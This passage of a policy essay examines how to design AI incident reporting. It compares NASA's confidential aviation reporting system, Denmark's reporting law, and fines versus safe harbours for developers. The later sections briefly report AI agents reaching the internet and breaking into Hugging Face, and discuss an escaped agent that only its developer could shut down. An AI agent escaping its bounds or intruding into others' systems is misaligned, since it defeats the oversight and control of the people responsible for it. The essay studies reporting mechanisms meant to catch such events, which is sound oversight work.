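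A single place to send reports solves part of this problem. The US Coast Guard runs a National Response Center that takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and its staff route each one to the right agency. By contrast, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, notes that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other. Even with a single place to send reports, a legislature would still have to name the body that judges the company afterwards.

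### A single agency can hide bad news too

If one agency had the whole job of detecting and escalating AI failures, everybody would know whom to blame, but officials who know they will be blamed have a reason to avoid hearing bad news.

Political scientists call this blame avoidance, which Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) define broadly as anything officeholders do to protect themselves when an event might attract blame. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* divides it into three kinds. Officials can manage how a story looks, put somebody else in charge, or follow procedures that are easy to defend. An AI agency might announce a failure on a holiday, hand its monitoring to a contractor, or require extensive paperwork to protect itself from accusations of carelessness. The last two can leave the public with an organisation in which nobody seems responsible.

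Wei and Heim point out that regulators sometimes have a motive not to invite incident reports, because the reports may make them look bad. This problem could be acute for an AI regulator with the power to block models, since every report about a model it had let through would also reflect on its own judgement. Agencies that don't regulate usually face less of this pressure.

Officials don't always give in to the temptation to hide failures. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made public an incident in its own tests. But AISI isn't a regulator and hadn't approved the model for sale, so it had less to lose than a licensing body would.

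Clear accountability can conflict with candour in a hierarchy as well as in a network. A hierarchy makes it easier to identify who should have acted on a report, but it doesn't make the report more likely to reach them.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn TWA's.

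The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report such mistakes but doubted that they would admit them to their regulator, so it asked NASA to collect the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it doesn't let the system's analysts hold jobs with the FAA or the airlines at the same time.

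Suppose that a pilot accidentally descends below the assigned altitude on 1 June.

1. By 11 June, the pilot sends NASA a report. A strip at the top carries the pilot's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. One of them may phone the pilot to ask for more detail.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date, sends it back to the pilot and keeps no copy. It deletes anything else that might identify the people involved.
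4. If the cause looks dangerous to others, such as a confusing chart, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever can fix it.
5. If the FAA notices the descent on radar, it can still open a case and find that the pilot broke the rules. The pilot shows the stamped strip, and the FAA imposes no fine or suspension.

The rules come from the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA promises not to ask NASA for identities, and NASA promises not to give them. The waiver in step 5 applies only to inadvertent violations that involve no crime or accident and don't show the pilot to be unfit to fly. The pilot must also have had no violation on record for five years.

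The FAA therefore gives up very little, since it has only agreed not to use the pilot's own report. It can still investigate anything it learns from another source and record a violation, and that record removes the pilot's protection for the next five years. The pilot remains accountable by Bovens's definition, because the FAA asks the questions, reaches a judgement and can impose consequences next time.

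Confidentiality does not cover reports of crimes or accidents. NASA passes these to the authorities with the names attached and tells people not to send them. A pilot who has damaged an aircraft would do better to talk to a lawyer.

### What the number of reports proves

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. By April 2026 it had collected more than 2.3 million reports and sent out over 8,150 alerts.

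The 2023 surge in ASRS reports doesn't prove that the design works, because it was probably mostly due to flights returning after airlines cut most of them early in the pandemic. The yearly totals were 107,879 in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023, so 2023 didn't quite match 2019. Still, people often treat these numbers as proof, and AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* relays NASA's view that the surge was a good sign.

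A rise in reports can mean more flying, more danger or more honesty, and a fall is just as ambiguous. AIN (2025) describes a separate voluntary programme, run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation, in which monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June while regulatory violations fell from six to none. The foundation cautioned that staff might have stopped taking part, rather than flying having become safer. Its later review of this year's reports, ACSF (2026), concludes that the data can direct attention to where the risk lies but can't yet measure how much the risk has changed.

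*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns of the same problem for AI. If the number of incidents doubles, AI systems may have become more harmful, or people may be using them more. It proposes estimating exposure and harm separately.

The alerts are better evidence. In 2023, after a report of confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted cross and move it closer to the runway. Nobody knows whether this prevented a collision, and NASA calls the number of accidents prevented unknowable. NASA doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and can only ask others to act on them. In February 2026 it issued 36 alerts from 8,846 reports, or about one for every 246, so the staff also filter heavily.

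### Denmark's natural experiment

Denmark offers a better test of whether protection produces reports, because it removed some of the protection by accident and later added much more.

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law required the country's aviation authority to disclose the contents of its incident reports. Airlines complained, and the accident investigators stopped sending the authority extra information. In 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of its directors. Publicity alone seems to have caused the drop, since the change did not involve penalties.

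Prosecution may also discourage reporting. In 1998 a Delta jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam because a Boeing 747 was crossing the runway under tow. In the criminal case that followed, the court found three controllers partly to blame but didn't punish them. Moxon reports in *Flight International* that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, cited the case as an example of this effect and linked it to a 50% drop in reports.

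In 2001, the Danish parliament voted unanimously to change the law on aviation reporting. Failing to report became illegal, the authorities could no longer prosecute anyone on the basis of their own report, and disclosing a report became an offence. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* calls this last rule perhaps unusual. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) says reports of flight operations rose by more than 75% over the first two years. Air traffic controllers sent about 870 of the 3,617 reports in 2002, many of them about a type of event the authority had rarely heard of before.

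This is strong evidence that the law increased reporting, but the rise may not have restored reports to their 1996 level. If they had stayed at half that level until 2001, a 75% rise would have brought them to only about 88% of it. The law also made reporting compulsory and safe at the same time, so we can't tell from the figures how much each change contributed. The fall in reports after 1997 is better evidence that confidentiality encourages reporting.

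Christensen gives one set of figures that may show safety improving. In late 2002 the authority ran a campaign about aircraft straying onto runways. Private pilots were involved in 23 such cases that year, 52 in 2003, and then 31, 18 and 9. The jump in 2003 probably reflects better reporting. The later fall may be real, because total reports, which averaged about 3,700 a year, did not collapse over the same period. Analysts had also traced most of the problem to a single airport with a complicated layout, which would have been hard to do without the reports.

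The European Union adopted a similar directive in 2003. The European Commission (2021) evaluated the regulation that now governs reporting and found that it had brought improvements but also had some gaps.

### Nine industries

Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that most systems tried either to learn from mistakes or to hold people responsible for them, and few tried to do both. That choice tended to shape the rest of a system's design.

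| | Systems for learning | Systems for accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Often an agency that doesn't regulate | Usually the regulator |
| Duty to report | Usually voluntary | Usually mandatory |
| Typical events | Near misses and hazards | Deaths, injuries and other serious harm |
| Reporter's identity | Often removed | Usually known to the regulator |
| What follows | Alerts and lessons | Audits, orders or fines |

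An industry can have both kinds. Aviation has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, alongside compulsory reports of accidents.

Mandatory reporting to an enforcer can also work, though advocates of blame-free reporting sometimes neglect it. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of state laws that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10%, possibly because companies took more care. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there kept quiet even when the thieves had also taken the key. Where states closed that loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13%.

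Accountability systems also produce evasive answers. When US road safety officials investigated car defects, manufacturers replied in confusing language and denied that the problems affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the fault the officials had identified.

Copying NASA's design isn't enough to make people report. NASA also runs a confidential system for railway near misses, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies had joined it by 2022, and some of those left because they thought it didn't work. The count gives small local lines the same weight as national railways, so the system may cover more of the industry than the figure suggests. In aviation, the FAA had involved the airlines and their workers from the start, and it runs some of its other voluntary programmes with trade unions.

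Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would take part as readily as airlines do. AI companies compete fiercely, guard details of their models that an investigator would need, and have almost no unions. AI failures also occur in hospitals, banks and pharmacies, whereas aviation incidents mostly stay within aviation. And if the agency becomes too close to the companies that report to it, it could end up serving them instead of watching them.

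Removing names from a report protects AI companies less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots could have made the same mistake, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. A report about a hacking test on an unreleased research model would point to one of perhaps five companies, however carefully an analyst edited it.

### Fines, lawsuits and safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal promise that people who report under set conditions won't face certain penalties. AI companies so far have only weak versions, such as California's public-records exemption and the EU code's assurance that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. GovAI wants to test stronger ones.

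None of this necessarily stops someone suing a developer from requesting the developer's copy of the report. Sidhu and colleagues propose a model report form that asks for a system's known limitations and the suspected causes of the incident. These are sensible questions, but the answers would be close to the most useful evidence a claimant's lawyer could present in court.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists low cost among the benefits of incident reporting, since a company pays only when something has gone wrong. The paperwork is cheap, but any resulting lawsuits may cost far more. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't demand the reports. They also cite research on companies that keep fewer records because they fear litigation. Missing records are worse than a missing report because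 nobody can investigate later.

Fines for concealment, by contrast, encourage reporting. Suppose a developer discovers an incident nobody else knows about, and it cares only about money. If it stays silent and the incident comes out anyway, lawsuits will cost it $3 million, plus the fine. If it reports and claimants can use the report, lawsuits will also cost $3 million. If the law keeps the report out of court, claimants have to rely on other evidence, and the expected cost falls to $1 million. The table shows how large the fine must be before reporting becomes cheaper than silence.

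| Chance that the truth comes out anyway | Claimants can use the report | Claimants can't use the report |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $27 million | $7 million |
| 50% | $3 million | No fine needed |

With these made-up numbers, raising the chance of exposure encourages self-reporting more than protecting the report does, and the two work well together. This is a reason to fund outside researchers and let victims report, even if a legislature mainly wants companies to report on themselves.

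Victims bear part of the cost of a safe harbour. If the developer would have reported anyway, victims lose $2 million when the report is protected. If the developer would have kept quiet and had a 10% chance of exposure, victims would have received only $300,000 on average, so they are better off with the $1 million they get after a protected report. Whether victims gain overall depends on how often each case occurs, which nobody seems to have measured for AI.

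A fine for late reporting should start small, grow with the delay and always stay well below the fine for concealment. Suppose the deadline for reporting an incident is day 15, and a manager discovers on day 40 that an engineer knew about it on day 1. If the fine for reporting late is as large as the fine for never reporting, the manager gains nothing by reporting the incident.

Denmark's law punishes failure to report and protects what the report contains. But it protects individual pilots and controllers, whereas the AI laws put the duty to report on companies. It's easier to defend forgiving a tired pilot than forgiving a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that skipped a safety check. A safe harbour for AI could therefore give individual engineers strong protection and companies only a reduced fine.

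### Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) propose combining three kinds of report. Organisations would have to report certain incidents. Individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, under clear guidelines. Members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups would have an easy way to report anything they noticed.

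Voluntary, mandatory and public reporting each cover a weakness in the others. In healthcare, voluntary reporting alone left gaps, and the reports were often too different to compare. Mandatory reports can supply most of the volume, as they do at the US Food and Drug Administration, where one analysis estimated that device manufacturers send about 90% of the reports in the main database. But a mandate covers only the events and companies that lawmakers thought of. Members of the public can report on anyone, but most won't. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers with a faulty product had told the shop or service provider, and only 10% had told a government agency.

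In what CSET calls a "federated" framework, a central authority would set minimum standards for all three kinds, and agencies and private bodies would adapt them to their own fields. This is roughly a network with shared rules. Dixon and Frase also want an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board does this for air crashes but has no power to regulate, which Wei and Heim think makes companies more willing to cooperate.

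Robusto (2025), in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, proposed something smaller, a voluntary national hub. It would be quicker to set up and would probably collect useful reports of near misses, but the companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to use it.

The hybrid proposal handles the basic trade-off fairly well. Serious harm must by law be reported to a regulator, and reporters know they may face consequences. Near misses are reported to a body that can't punish them. The proposal predates the state laws and the break-ins of 2026, and it doesn't settle which events should go to which body, which is the hardest part to get right.

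### Where the conflict remains

For near misses, good design removes most of the trade-off between sharing information and holding people to account, because an agency needs to know about an event that harmed nobody but doesn't need to punish anyone for it. About 26 May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet. Under a rule like the FAA's, an engineer on that team would have had until 5 June to file a protected report, and outside analysts would have read it by 12 June, four weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This assumes the engineer thought the event worth reporting, and the analysts couldn't have ordered OpenAI to do anything.

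Confidential reporting is much harder when the danger is ongoing. NASA can warn the FAA about a misleading chart without saying who misread it. But an agency that hears of an escaped AI agent has to know who developed it, because the developer may be the only one able to shut it down. The body that receives the report would have to name the company at once, and companies would know this in advance. The most important reports would therefore get the least protection, so the law has to rely on duties and fines to obtain them.

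Free sharing inside a network can also break the promise of confidentiality that led people to report. If NASA were in a network whose members shared everything, the FAA would soon have the names of the pilots who filed reports. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has this problem because the head of the Federal Trade Commission is one of its leaders. The Force could promise that reports won't reach investigators, but without a law to back the promise, a company's lawyers might not rely on it much.

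Such a barrier has to be simple enough for officials to remember, unlike the "wall" that confused FBI staff before the attacks of 11 September 2001. An AI network could let the body that receives a report tell everybody what happened but not who reported it, with exceptions only for ongoing danger and crimes.

The receiving body must be accountable too. It can partly achieve this without naming anyone, by publishing how many reports it received, how long it took to read them, and which alerts got a reply. Accounting for how it handled a particular report is harder. NASA destroys the original reports after analysing them, which protects confidentiality. But if a crash followed a warning that the analysts had misjudged, investigators might have only an edited summary to work from. This problem is easier to solve for AI, because a developer's logs can record what its agents did. If the law requires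 developers to keep those logs, the receiving body can destroy its copy of a report and an investigator with a court order can still find out what happened.
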